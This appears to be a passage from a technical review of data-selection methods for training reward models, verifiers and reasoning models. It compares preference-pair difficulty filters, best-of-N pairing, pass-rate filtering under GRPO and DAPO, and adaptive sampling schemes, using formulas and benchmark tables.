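Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) recommend the opposite in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*. They use a DPO-trained generator to give each answer a score proportional to the increase in its log probability during that training. They keep the 10% of pairs in which the chosen answer's score has the smallest lead over the rejected answer's.

Qi and colleagues' reason is that the Bradley-Terry loss changes a model most on pairs it can't yet separate. The size of the update is proportional to σ(−gap), which is 0.5 when the scores are equal and 0.02 when the chosen answer leads by 4. *Keep the Best, Forget the REST* starts from the same fact, but its method removes ambiguous pairs because they can dominate the updates and make the model generalise worse. Strictly, Qi and colleagues' argument also applies only to the gap in the model being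 trained, but they measure the gap with a different model.

They trained reward models with 2 billion parameters on four datasets and tested them on RewardBench:

| Dataset | Random 10% | Smallest-gap 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP (385,000 pairs) | 68.8 | 70.6 | 70.1 |
| Skywork (77,000) | 71.9 | 75.9 | 78.1 |
| UltraFeedback (61,000) | 70.2 | 73.3 | 73.9 |
| RLHFlow (100,000) | 73.9 | 75.2 | 75.6 |

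The selected pairs beat random ones on every dataset, but they beat the full dataset only on SHP. They also did worse than random pairs in the Reasoning category on three of the four datasets. With the Skywork data, the Reasoning score was 61.4 for the selected pairs and 83.5 for the full set.

Qi and colleagues tested a rival selection method from *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025), which warns against difficult examples. That method also beat random choice on all four datasets, by 0.4 to 1.8 points. In that paper's own experiments, four base models trained with DPO did better without the examples that had the highest validation loss. The order of the examples hardly mattered. Difficult examples did more harm in the dataset known to contain mislabelled pairs.

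### Three meanings of "hard"

A pair can be hard because the two answers are almost equally good, because the label is wrong, or because the current reward model is making a mistake. These cases need different treatment.

Suppose the current reward model scores the better answer g points above the worse one, and the label is wrong with probability e. Under the Bradley-Terry loss, a correct label widens the gap with strength σ(−g), and a wrong label narrows it with strength σ(g). The average push in the right direction is

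$$(1-e)\,\sigma(-g) - e\,\sigma(g) = \sigma(-g) - e .$$

| Situation | g | e | Average push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model unsure, label reliable | 0.2 | 5% | 0.40 |
| Model unsure, label close to a coin flip | 0.2 | 45% | 0.00 |
| Model confident and right, label reliable | 4 | 1% | 0.01 |
| Model wrong, label reliable | −2 | 5% | 0.83 |
| Model right, label usually wrong | 2 | 95% | −0.83 |

For example, a reward model might give nearly equal scores to two solutions that are identical except that one has 7 × 8 = 56 and the other has 7 × 8 = 54. If the label is right, the pair is excellent training data, because only the multiplication could explain the label. If the answer key is wrong and the label is reversed, the reward model learns from the same pair to favor the miscalculation, and nothing else in the pair offsets this. An easy pair, such as a full solution and a two-line guess, is less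 likely to be mislabeled. But its answers also differ in length and layout, so the reward model could learn to prefer long answers without learning any arithmetic.

A filter that uses only the reward model's scores can't distinguish pairs on which people would disagree from pairs with a clear difference that the model hasn't learned. It also can't distinguish the model's mistakes from labeling mistakes, because the model prefers the rejected answer in both cases.

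Lin and colleagues use the absolute size of the score gap between the two answers, while Qi and colleagues use its signed value. If the scoring model prefers the rejected answer by 4 points, the pair counts as very easy under the first rule and very hard under the second, so both rules keep it even though it may well be mislabelled.

Active learning avoids much of this problem because somebody checks the label after the model selects an example. People read the convincing wrong answers in PRM800K, and the Skywork team relabelled pairs it found through its reward model's errors. The success of these methods supports finding and checking the model's mistakes, not training on hard examples without checking their labels.

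Label errors can't easily explain the oracle result, though. With perfect labels, the formula favours pairs whose answers the model scores similarly, yet Wibisono and colleagues found that easier pairs worked better. One possible reason is that a small difference in quality is hard to pick out from the irrelevant differences between two answers, particularly for a small base model. The formula measures how strongly training on a pair changes the gap between that pair's scores, not how well what the model learns carries over to other pairs.

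In *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for LLM Alignment?*, Huang, Wu and colleagues also find a contradiction between two common measures, the margin according to a separate reward model and the margin implied by the model being trained. They propose a measure that combines the two. By the calculation above, the most useful pair would have a wide margin according to a trusted judge and a narrow or reversed one according to the model in training.

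### Using the strength of a preference

A developer can keep close pairs and train the reward model to give the two answers similar scores. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) does this with information that the usual labels leave out, such as how many annotators agreed. It puts comparisons into small groups, ranks each group from strongest to weakest preference, and trains the reward model to give stronger preferences wider score gaps.

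For a group of two, with gap s₁ for the stronger preference and s₂ for the weaker one, the loss is

$$-\log\left(\frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1}+e^{s_2}+1}\cdot\frac{e^{s_2}}{e^{s_2}+1}\right).$$

The 1 in each denominator stands for a gap of zero, so the loss also penalises ranking a pair the wrong way round. The loss is 0.72 if the gap is 2 for the stronger preference and 1 for the weaker, and 1.53 if the gaps are swapped. The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss on the two pairs is 0.44 either way, because it does not depend on which preference was stronger. With one comparison in a group, the new loss reduces to the Bradley-Terry loss.

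Kaufmann and colleagues tested several signs of preference strength on MultiPref, a dataset with four annotations per comparison. Training with annotator agreement as the sign raised the RewardBench 2 score by 3.0 points over the ordinary loss, and matched that loss's final score with about 30% fewer pairs. Using annotators' own statements that a preference was slight or clear added only 0.6 points, which could be chance. Response time worked poorly, possibly because annotators also had to give ratings and reasons, which took time however strong the preference was.

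As a control, they ranked the comparisons at random. This still beat the ordinary loss on MultiPref's test pairs, though not on RewardBench 2, so part of the gain on MultiPref came from the form of the loss rather than from information about preference strength. The useful signal is also expensive, because measuring agreement takes several annotations per pair.

### The best and worst of N samples

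A developer can also control the margin when building the pairs. A common recipe is to sample N answers to a prompt, score them with an existing reward model, and pair the best with either the worst or a random one of the rest. A larger N makes the chosen answer better, but also changes which comparisons the dataset contains.

Pukdee and colleagues analyse both effects. Let F(y) be the share of the generator's answers that score no higher than y. In the simplest case, the rejected answer is an independent sample and no single answer is common. The gap that the new reward model learns between answers y and y′ is then

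$$(N-1)\,\log\frac{F(y)}{F(y')} .$$

The gap between answers at the 90th and 60th percentiles is 0.41 when N is 2 and 6.1 when N is 16. A wider gap makes the right order easier to learn, because the reward model can make larger errors without reversing the two answers.

As N grows, the pairs cover less of the generator's range. With N = 2, a fifth of the chosen answers come from the middle fifth of that range, but this share falls to 1.6% with N = 8 and 0.03% with N = 16. The same is true of the rejected answers when they are the worst of N. A large N therefore produces many comparisons between excellent and terrible answers, and almost none between two ordinary ones.

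In a synthetic test, large N did better when there were few pairs. From 8,192 pairs upward, N = 2 did at least as well, and with 131,072 pairs it scored up to 10 points higher than N = 8. On real prompts from UltraFeedback, 2,048 pairs with N = 16 were as good as 8,192 pairs with N = 2, although the smaller set needed twice as many generated answers. As the number of pairs grew, small N caught up with large N on these prompts but never did better.

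Pukdee and colleagues recommend a large N when labels are scarce and a small N when they are plentiful. They count log₂N comparisons for each choice of the best answer, but that is the number of rounds in a knockout tournament. Choosing the best of 16 answers takes 15 comparisons, so 2,048 choices would take 30,720, compared with 8,192 for the dataset with N = 2. A large N therefore saves work only if a labeller can pick the best answer at a glance, as with images.

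The choice of generator also matters, because the gap a reward model learns between two answers grows with the share of samples that fall between them. A developer who wants the reward model to separate correct solutions from near misses needs a generator that produces many imperfect but plausible solutions. Pukdee and colleagues found that the reward model became less accurate when they raised the share of high-scoring answers to GSM8K problems, and that raising the share of low-scoring answers helped on a safety dataset.

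Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, found a related limit when training generators with DPO. When they paired the best of N answers with the worst, raising N from 5 to 200 did not steadily improve results, and with some models it made them worse. They then took 200 answers per prompt and compared pairs from seven points in the score distribution. The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 when the chosen answer is always the highest-scoring one.

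| Rejected answer | Llama base | Llama instruct | Mistral base | Mistral instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 16.8 | 43.1 | 15.9 | 33.5 |
| 2 standard deviations below the mean | 19.1 | 48.1 | 19.6 | 34.2 |
| 1 below | 18.6 | 47.8 | 17.3 | 31.7 |
| Mean | 17.8 | 47.7 | 17.3 | 28.9 |
| 1 above | 17.6 | 38.1 | 16.1 | 23.3 |
| 2 above | 10.6 | 25.9 | 8.0 | 19.8 |

Pairs of answers with very close scores gave the worst results for every model, but pairs of the highest- and lowest-scoring answers were never the best. These highest-lowest pairs also gave the lowest training loss, which Xiao and colleagues read as a sign of overfitting. The worst of 200 answers may be so obviously bad that the generator learns little from avoiding it.

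They recommend taking the chosen answer from all N samples and the rejected one from only five. With this method, results improved fairly steadily up to 200 samples. They treat the worst of five as a stand-in for an answer two standard deviations below the mean, but if scores are normally distributed, it averages only 1.2 standard deviations below. According to the table, this difference would lower the results by at most two or three points.

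### Dropping prompts whose rejected answers are poor

A very bad rejected answer may also be a sign of a bad prompt. In *R.I.P*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) start from the idea that an unclear prompt leads to poor, widely varying answers. They took 20,000 prompts that people had typed into a chatbot, sampled 64 answers to each from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and paired the best with the worst by ArmoRM's scores. They kept a prompt only if its rejected answer was longer and higher-scoring than the median rejected answer and the score gap between its two answers was below the median.

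Only 4,538 of the 20,000 prompts passed the filter. Training the generator on them with DPO gave a length-adjusted win rate of 57.8% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 48.4% for the full set. The filtered prompts also gave a higher win rate than unfiltered sets of the same size, so the gain didn't come from having less data. The method also raised the win rate from 25.2% to 34.6% on a dataset with human ratings.

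The rejected answer's quality seems to matter more than the size of the gap, although this result looks like support for narrow pairs. GPT-4 judged 31.6% of the original prompts to be low-quality. Filtering by the gap alone reduced this share to 26.5%, while filtering by the rejected answer's score reduced it to 7.9%. The result also doesn't conflict with the poor performance of very close pairs in Xiao and colleagues' experiments, because a "narrow" gap between the best and worst of 64 answers can still be wide by ordinary standards.

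Part of the benefit may come from avoiding the worst answers rather than from dropping prompts. When Yu and colleagues kept every prompt but took the rejected answer from the bottom quarter instead of the very bottom, the score on Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, rose from 37.9 to 40.7, compared with 43.1 for the full filter. On AlpacaEval 2, changing only the rejected answer did not improve the score.

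All of these results are for generators, and a reward model may need the examples that the filter removes. In best-of-N selection, the reward model has to give low scores to whatever bad answers the generator writes, including short and broken ones. The filter can also remove prompts that are difficult but not poor in quality. Yu and colleagues note that many of the prompts with wide gaps were technical questions, including ones about code, and were not necessarily bad. A hard but clearly stated mathematics problem can have one excellent answer and many terrible ones, which may be a reason to keep it when training a reward model.

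## Filtering prompts by pass rate

Many teams select prompts by pass rate before they choose individual answers. In *AgentV-RL*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) sample eight solutions to each mathematics question and drop the question if all are right or all are wrong. They train a 4-billion-parameter generative verifier on the rest. It checks a solution forwards from the question and backwards from the answer, and can run Python code. Choosing among 128 solutions per problem, it picked a correct one for 79.0% of 500 MATH problems, compared with 72.4% for Qwen3-4B without this training and 70.2% for the Qwen team's 7-billion-parameter process reward model. The verifier differs from the other models in its training, its use of code and its two-way check, so we can't tell from these scores how much the filter contributed.

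Hu and Chong (2026), in *SWE-CRITIX*, filter more strictly in the first stage of training a verifier for coding agents. They keep only software issues with both successful and failed attempts, take one of each per issue, and have GPT-5.5 write an analysis of why one worked and the other didn't. About one issue in eight qualified, which gave them 10,390 attempts. For the second stage, reinforcement learning, they use all the remaining failed attempts, including those on issues the agent never solved, and add an equal number of successes from as many issues as possible.

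Accuracy on held-out issues rose from 57% to 66% after the first stage and to 78% after the second. The original model caught almost none of the failed attempts, while the verifier caught 62% of them after the first stage. Accuracy alone understates this improvement, because approving every attempt would also score 66%.

When a generative verifier is trained by reinforcement learning, the solutions to a question may all be correct or all be wrong, and so may the verifier's verdicts on a single solution. Filtering the questions doesn't prevent uniform verdicts. A question with four correct and four wrong solutions stays in the dataset, but if the verifier already judges all eight correctly every time, it learns nothing more from them. Zhang and colleagues therefore filter again during training, dropping any solution whose verdicts all earned the same reward. Heimdall filtered only by whether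 the solutions were correct.

### Why equal rewards produce no update

These verifiers, like many reasoning models, learn with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model makes G attempts at each prompt, and training compares the attempts with each other. The advantage of attempt i is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}.$$

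The update makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage. Subtracting the mean makes the update less noisy, and dividing by s puts easy and hard prompts on a similar scale.

Suppose that a pass earns 1, a failure earns 0, and k of the G attempts pass. The mean is k/G and the standard deviation is √(k(G − k))/G, so

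$$A_{\text{pass}} = \sqrt{\frac{G-k}{k}}, \qquad A_{\text{fail}} = -\sqrt{\frac{k}{G-k}}.$$

If four of eight attempts pass, each pass gets an advantage of 1 and each failure gets −1. If only one passes, it gets 2.65 and each of the seven failures gets −0.38. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every numerator is zero. The standard deviation s is also zero, so implementations either set the advantage to zero directly or add a tiny constant to s, which has the same effect. The attempts then form a zero-variance group, and their rewards have no influence on the model, however much compute it took to generate them.

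Dropping a zero-variance group therefore doesn't change the direction of the reward gradient. Any benefit has to come from replacing the group with a more useful one or from not generating it.

### The case for a pass rate near one half

Mixed rewards are most likely at a pass rate of one half, but the peak is broad. With eight attempts, a prompt with a pass rate of 0.3 or 0.7 still gets mixed rewards 94% of the time.

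Mixed groups may also differ in how much they contribute. Sha and colleagues note that the squared advantages in a mixed group always have the same sum, so a group with one success contributes as much as an evenly split one. Koyluoglu sums the absolute advantages instead, and by that measure a group of eight with one success contributes 66% as much as an evenly split one. By either measure, a pass rate of one half is best, but 0.7 is nearly as good.

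In *SPEED-RL*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2025) define the signal-to-noise ratio of an update as the squared length of the average update divided by the variance of the update. They prove that this ratio is less than 4Np(1 − p), where N is the number of attempts and p is the pass rate, when p is below 1/4 or above 3/4. With 16 attempts at a pass rate of 1%, the ratio is below 0.64, so the noise outweighs the signal. This is a good argument against extreme pass rates, but it doesn't show that a pass rate of one half is best, because the bound doesn't cover pass rates between 1/4 and 3/4.

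Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, go further. Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the starting model. The reward and the penalty together define an ideal final model. Bae and colleagues measure how much a prompt can teach by the divergence D between the starting model and the ideal one, and state that

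$$D \ge \frac{p(1-p)}{2\beta^2},$$

which is largest at p = 1/2. But for pass-or-fail rewards, their formulas also give D exactly:

$$D = \log\!\left(1-p+p\,e^{1/\beta}\right) - \frac{p}{\beta}.$$

With β = 1 and p = 0.9, D is 0.035, below the supposed minimum of 0.045, so the inequality doesn't hold in general. But its right-hand side is a good approximation to D when β is large. The exact D peaks at a pass rate of 0.42 when β = 1 and 0.10 when β = 0.1, and the peak falls further as β decreases.

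This is expected, since a model has the most to learn from problems it usually fails. The better argument for a pass rate of one half is that a few attempts at a very hard problem will probably all fail. This argument gets weaker with more attempts, since at a pass rate of 0.05, 64 attempts give mixed rewards 96% of the time.

A pass rate of one half is also a less useful target for a verifier than for a generator. A generator seldom reaches the right number by luck, so if it passes half the time, it can sometimes solve the problem. A verifier that guesses is also right half the time, so a narrow band around one half would favour solutions the verifier can't judge. If a verifier's judgment contradicts the label every time, the group has zero variance and the filter removes it. This removes some wrong labels, but it also hides the verifier's most consistent mistakes, which active learning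 is meant to find. The experiments below all train generators, so they don't show how much this matters for verifiers.

### Filtering after sampling

DAPO, a variant of GRPO from 2025, includes a step called dynamic sampling, which samples responses to more prompts than the batch needs, discards the groups with zero variance, and repeats until the batch is full. If a share u of the groups has zero variance, this takes about 1/(1 − u) times as many samples, which is twice as many when u is 50% and five times as many when u is 80%. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Act Only When It Pays*, found that only about 20% of prompts still gave mixed rewards late in the training of a 7-billion-parameter model. So DAPO tends to need more samples per batch as training goes on.

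Bae and colleagues use a narrower filter. They sample 16 attempts at each prompt, keep the prompt if its observed pass rate falls inside a band such as 0.25 to 0.75, and continue until they have kept 16 prompts. They tested several bands on a 3-billion-parameter model with five mathematics benchmarks. The last column excludes one of these, AIME, because it has only 30 problems, so a single problem moves the five-benchmark average by 0.67 points.

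| Observed pass rates kept | Average of five benchmarks (%) | Average without AIME (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 26.3 | 32.1 |
| Between 0 and 1, excluding both | 28.1 | 34.4 |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 28.4 | 32.2 |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 29.8 | 34.8 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 30.1 | 35.9 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 29.9 | 35.7 |

(The second row gives the average of the five published scores. The paper prints 27.3.)

Bae and colleagues conclude that results improve steadily as the band narrows. Without AIME, the improvement is less steady, but the two narrowest bands still do best. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the average rose from 39.6% without a filter to 39.9% when they dropped only the zero-variance prompts, and to 41.8% with the 0.3 to 0.7 band.

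Six one-sided filters, which removed only easy prompts or only hard ones, all did worse than no filter, with averages between 23.8% and 25.9%. The harm from removing only the prompts that always fail is hard to explain, since those prompts contribute almost nothing under GRPO. Batches that lean towards easy or hard prompts may make training less effective, but the gaps are small enough that noise could explain some of them.

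Filtering to a narrow band of pass rates reduces the number of updates needed but discards more samples. With a band of 0.4 to 0.6, the model needed less than half as many updates to beat the best unfiltered result, but filling each batch took so long that training was slower overall. Even for an ideal prompt, with a true pass rate of exactly 0.5, the pass rate measured over 16 attempts falls within this band only 55% of the time, compared with 92% for a band of 0.3 to 0.7.

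SPEED-RL reduces the waste by screening each prompt with four to eight attempts and generating the rest only if those results are mixed. A short screen also rejects many usable hard prompts. At a pass rate of 5%, four attempts give mixed results 19% of the time, while 16 attempts give them 56% of the time. Zhang and colleagues reported training two to six times as fast, but in September 2025 they posted a notice that they were investigating a problem with the paper and that its results might change.

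### Predicting from earlier results

A prompt that gave equal rewards last time will probably do so again. When Zheng and colleagues trained a model for several passes over the same prompts, more than 90% of the zero-variance prompts in a given pass had already been zero-variance in an earlier one. Their method, GRESO, uses this history to skip prompts before sampling. If a prompt's last z groups all had zero variance, GRESO skips it with probability

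$$1 - q^{\,z}.$$

With q = 0.5, the method skips the prompt half the time after one such group and 87.5% of the time after three. It keeps separate values of q for prompts that always pass and prompts that always fail, and adjusts both during training so that about 8% of the sampled groups are all passes and 17% are all failures. It never excludes a prompt permanently, because about 20% of the prompts that were once zero-variance later gave mixed rewards.

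GRESO needs several visits to the same prompt before it has much history to use. In Koyluoglu's experiments, the average problem came up far less than once in a training run. His method, the Thompson-sampled curriculum, therefore groups similar problems and learns about each group as a whole:

1. Before training, the model answers every problem eight times. Each problem goes into one of nine bins, according to whether it has zero, one, two or up to eight passes.
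2. Each bin gets an estimate of its reward spread, which is the standard deviation of the rewards within a group of attempts. The estimate is a normal distribution with mean m and variance v, starting at 0.3 and 0.01.
3. For each place in the batch, the method draws a random number from every bin's distribution. It picks the bin with the highest number and takes a random problem from it.
4. The model makes G attempts at each chosen problem and learns from all of them with ordinary GRPO.
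5. Each observed spread moves the estimate for its bin. After the first group, the mean moves about 22% of the way towards the observed value, so a spread of 0.5 raises it from 0.30 to 0.34.
6. The variance of every unused bin grows slightly, so the method eventually tries that bin again.

The random draw in the third step is called Thompson sampling. The draw for a bin with an uncertain estimate is sometimes high, so the method keeps sampling from bins that looked unpromising earlier. It took most problems from the bins with three to five passes out of eight.

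Koyluoglu tested the method in ten batch configurations, tuning the learning rate separately for each method and configuration. It beat uniform sampling in seven of them, and its average gain over all ten was 0.64 points. The best accuracy rose from 41.6% to 42.9%, compared with 37.5% before training. The average gain depends a good deal on the learning rate. It is 0.26 points if both methods use a rate of 0.00001, and 1.31 points at twice that rate.

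The gain came mostly from solving problems more reliably. The share of problems that the model solved in all 16 attempts rose from 14.2% with uniform sampling to 15.1%, while the share it solved at least once didn't improve. The untrained model already solved most of the problems that became reliable in 12 to 15 of 16 attempts. When Koyluoglu doubled the rank of the small adapter through which the model learns, the gain in one configuration fell from 2.01 points to 0.48, so the size of the gain depends on training settings unrelated to the prompts.

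### Predicting before the first attempt

Another model can supply the first estimate of a problem's difficulty. In ThinkPrior, Sha and colleagues have a 3-billion-parameter model answer each problem 16 times and use its pass rate as a starting estimate for the 7-billion-parameter model they are training. Because the two models differ, they give this estimate the weight of only about four observations, so the larger model's own results soon outweigh it. At each step, they select the problems with the highest estimated chance of mixed rewards.

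Over the first ten steps, 14% of the groups had zero variance, compared with 38% under uniform sampling. To isolate the effect of the starting guess, Sha and colleagues ran the same method 16 times with the smaller model's results and 16 times without them. Using the smaller model's results cut early zero-variance groups by 55% but made little difference to accuracy on MATH problems.

*Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (DEPO; Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) predicts a question's pass rate from its text. It trains BERT, a small language model, on results from the reinforcement learning run. It filters nothing for the first 100 steps, because the predictions would be too poor, and then drops questions whose predicted pass rate is outside 0.2 to 0.8. DEPO can estimate the pass rate of a question that the main model has never attempted, and it needs no extra samples.

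With a 7-billion-parameter model, DEPO raised average accuracy by 0.3 points on a training set of moderate difficulty, 0.8 on an easier one and 1.5 on a harder one. Zhao and colleagues explain that the gain was smallest on the moderate set because it had fewer questions at the extremes of difficulty, so there was less to filter out.

### What the filters cost

Each of these papers compares its method with DAPO or DAPO's dynamic sampling. The tests differ between rows, so figures are comparable only within a row.

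| Method | Cost with method | Cost with DAPO | Accuracy with method (%) | Accuracy with DAPO (%) | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRESO, 7B model | 6.3 million samples | 13.1 million samples | 57.5 | 57.8 | None |
| Thompson sampling, 1.7B model | 16,000 samples | 34,280 samples | 42.3 | 42.5 | 303,760 samples |
| ThinkPrior added to DAPO, 7B model | 7,381 samples | 8,256 samples | 60.5 | 60.5 | 4,000 samples from a smaller model |
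| DEPO, 1.5B model | 530 GPU hours | 905 GPU hours | 39.4 | 39.8 | 100 unfiltered steps, included in the cost |

The four methods come close to DAPO's accuracy with less compute, but none clearly beats it. GRESO's saving is the most convincing because it cut total training time from 178 hours to 88 without any preparation.

Thompson sampling uses 18,280 fewer samples per run than DAPO, but sorting the problems into bins first took 303,760 samples, 19 times as many as the training run itself. It therefore reduces the total number of samples only after 17 runs on the same problems. Koyluoglu suggests measuring only part of the pool or using fewer attempts per problem. ThinkPrior needs about five runs to save as many samples as its preparation used, though the smaller model's samples take less compute.

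A simpler option is to filter once before training and keep the selection fixed. In one of Koyluoglu's configurations, removing problems with zero or eight passes out of eight raised accuracy from 40.2% to 41.2%, compared with 42.3% for Thompson sampling. With two runs per method, a difference of about 0.8 points could easily arise by chance, so the advantage of updating the selection is uncertain. Bae and colleagues also found smaller gains from fixed selections. Their best one kept problems with pass rates from 0.2 to 0.8 and averaged 28.4%, compared with 29.8% when they applied the same band throughout training.

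### Whether removing zero-variance groups is what helps

Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) make the strongest claim for filtering in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*. They set out to explain why GRPO beats plain REINFORCE, an older method that uses the raw reward instead of comparing attempts within a group. With a reward of +1 for a pass and −1 for a failure, if every attempt at a problem fails, REINFORCE makes them all less likely without any evidence about what would work better.

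Xiong and colleagues changed REINFORCE one piece at a time, using a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and four attempts per problem. Removing the problems whose attempts all failed gave the largest improvement in reward. Removing those whose attempts all passed did little, and dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards added almost nothing once both kinds of problem had been removed. REINFORCE without either kind averaged 28.5% on three benchmarks, compared with 24.2% for plain REINFORCE and 28.4% for GRPO. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the averages were 56.4% for the filtered version, 53.9% for plain REINFORCE and 56.3% for GRPO.

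They conclude that GRPO's advantage comes mainly from ignoring problems whose attempts all fail. One of their results doesn't fit this explanation. Subtracting the group's mean reward also gives every attempt at such a problem an advantage of zero, so it should help about as much as removing the problem. But REINFORCE with only mean subtraction added did no better than the plain version, and it drifted further from the starting model. Removing these problems clearly helped REINFORCE, but the experiment doesn't show why GRPO works better.

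The result also has limited bearing on filters such as DAPO's, because GRPO, unlike REINFORCE, needs no protection from zero-variance groups.

There is good evidence that replacing zero-variance groups with more useful ones helps. Dynamic sampling beat ordinary GRPO in tests by Zheng and colleagues, though it also used more samples. *Cost-Aware Learning* (Mohri, Globerson and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to individual attempts. It reports an almost perfect correlation between the size of an attempt's advantage and the size of its effect on the model. Its method samples attempts for the update in proportion to the size of the advantage divided by the square root of the length, so it never picks one from a zero-variance group. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way matched GRPO's best accuracy with 51% fewer tokens in the updates. The method still generates every attempt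 first, so it doesn't reduce the amount of sampling, and some of the reduction in update tokens comes from preferring short attempts.

The share of zero-variance groups removed was a poor predictor of the gain in accuracy. Across Koyluoglu's ten configurations, Thompson sampling removed between 55% and 96% of these groups, and the correlation between the two measures was about zero. With only ten configurations, the true correlation could be anywhere from −0.63 to 0.63. He also tested a published method that favours problems with low rewards. More than half of its groups had zero variance, but it scored 40.7%, close to the 41.0% for Thompson sampling with the same grouping of problems.

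The gain from Thompson sampling was more closely related to variety, and was larger when each batch mixed several levels of difficulty (correlation 0.88). But when Koyluoglu then increased variety directly, accuracy improved much less than expected from this correlation. Variety may therefore accompany whatever causes the gain without causing it.

### How reliable a difficulty label is

DAPO doesn't require a prompt's true pass rate, because it only checks whether the attempts it has just sampled have mixed rewards. A filter that runs before training, or one that selects prompts within a band of pass rates, relies on an estimate from a few attempts. Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, tested how reliable such estimates are. They labelled 1,023 MATH problems as hard if a small Qwen model's observed pass rate was at most 10%, then repeated the labelling with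 new samples.

Chakma and colleagues measured agreement as the number of problems that both labellings called hard, divided by the number that at least one called hard. With 8 to 16 attempts per problem, agreement was 0.63 to 0.73. If the two sets of hard problems are the same size, between 16% and 23% of the problems in one are missing from the other. They estimate that an agreement of 0.90 would take 242 attempts per problem.

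Most of the disagreement between models from separate training runs came from sampling noise. Their agreement was 0.75, using 32 attempts per problem. Testing the same model twice gave only 0.80, so about four-fifths of the disagreement would have appeared without any difference in training.

Combining several noisy labels can make the selection worse. Chen and colleagues earlier described some problems as "unlearnable" because the model sometimes solved them but barely improved. Their rule left out any problem that earned no reward in a training run. Chakma and colleagues applied it to five training runs, starting from 292 hard problems. Excluding a problem if any run earned no reward on it left 74 problems, while excluding it only if all five runs earned none left 228. The stricter version dropped 218 problems, but the model solved 116 of them at least once in 128 later attempts.

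The model improved on the 156 problems in the original "unlearnable" set, at roughly a third of the rate for problems labelled learnable. In all five training runs, its average pass rate on the "unlearnable" set rose by 12 to 13 percentage points within 120 steps. A developer who removed these problems at the start would have lost that improvement.

Noisy labels matter less when the method uses them only to sort problems into bins. When Koyluoglu measured problems with 16 attempts instead of eight, 34% of them changed bins, but the average reward spread of each bin and the ranking of the bins stayed almost the same. Labels made with a different model are riskier. The difficulty ratings that come with his dataset, which are based on a stronger model, identified only about a third of the problems that gave his own model zero-variance groups.

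## Getting a signal from prompts that all pass or all fail

Dropping prompts whose samples all pass or all fail removes the easiest and hardest prompts from the training data, but the reward model may still have to score answers to prompts like them. If the generator solves a problem 2% of the time, there is a 72% chance that all 16 samples fail and the problem is dropped. A developer who later draws 100 answers to such a problem has an 87% chance of getting at least one right answer. Picking an answer at random would be right 2% of the time, so any improvement from 2% toward 87% depends on a reward model that has seen few problems this hard.

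Discarding these prompts can also leave the generator with too few training updates. In *No Prompt Left Behind*, Le, Jeon and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on problems so hard that it initially solved only about 2% of them. DAPO's dynamic sampling, which replaces groups whose samples all pass or all fail, had to sample about 50 times as many prompts to fill a batch. With 1.5 times as many samples as ordinary GRPO, it completed 32 updates, compared with 1,056 for GRPO, and averaged 35.1% over six benchmarks, compared with 49.9%. When run for as many updates as GRPO, it needed 5.3 times as many samples and averaged 49.6%.

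Several methods can still get a signal from these prompts. Most come from reinforcement learning, and the evidence for them concerns the generator. Only two, mixing generators and labelling individual steps, have been compared with alternatives on reward models.

### Drawing more samples

If a prompt's pass rate is p, the first pass takes 1/p samples on average, which is 20 at a pass rate of 5% and 100 at 1%. A developer who wants a 95% chance of a pass needs more, 59 and 299 samples respectively. Getting at least one pass and one failure takes an average of

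$$\frac1p+\frac1{1-p}-1$$

samples. That is only 3 at a pass rate of one half, and hardly more than 1/p on a hard prompt.

In *Reinforce-Ada*, Xiong, Ye and colleagues (2025) argue that most prompts whose sampled answers all pass or all fail do so only because too few answers were sampled. On a set of mathematics problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 26.5% at the first attempt but 81.3% at least once in 256 attempts. After some reinforcement learning, it got every answer right on 35.3% of the problems when sampled four times, but on only 10.2% when sampled 256 times.

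Sampling 256 answers to everything would be wasteful, and a short trial run can't reliably tell a hard prompt from an impossible one. Reinforce-Ada does without a trial by sampling until it has what it needs:

1. It draws a round of answers to every prompt in the batch.
2. It retires each prompt that has enough passes and enough failures.
3. It draws further rounds for the remaining prompts, up to a cap, which was 32 answers per prompt in the main tests.
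4. It picks a few answers from each prompt's pool for the update, half of them passes where possible. The main tests used four.
5. It subtracts the pass rate of the whole pool from each reward, because the selected answers would make every prompt look half solved.

With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, this method averaged 47.6% over four benchmarks. GRPO averaged 45.3% with four samples per prompt, 46.1% with eight and 47.3% with 16, and DAPO averaged 45.9%. Xiong and colleagues estimate that the method drew as many samples as GRPO would with eight to ten per prompt, so the fair comparison is with GRPO's 46.1%. Each update took 2.8 times as long as GRPO's with four samples. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the average rose from 53.3% to 54.6%, and updates took 1.6 times as long.

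On the smaller model, a version that sampled only until it found passes did no better than GRPO with eight samples. As a model improves, failures become rare, and the balanced version kept sampling to find them. The amount of sampling it needed fell during training, then rose again after about 300 updates.

*Curate the Learning Signal for Reinforcement Learning* compares the method with a variant that gives hard prompts more samples and more weight but doesn't require both a pass and a fail among the samples. On a 4-billion-parameter model, the variant averaged 60.9% over four benchmarks, no better than GRPO's 61.1%, while the version that requires both reached 62.3%. This makes sense because a prompt whose samples all pass or all fail produces no update, however much weight it gets.

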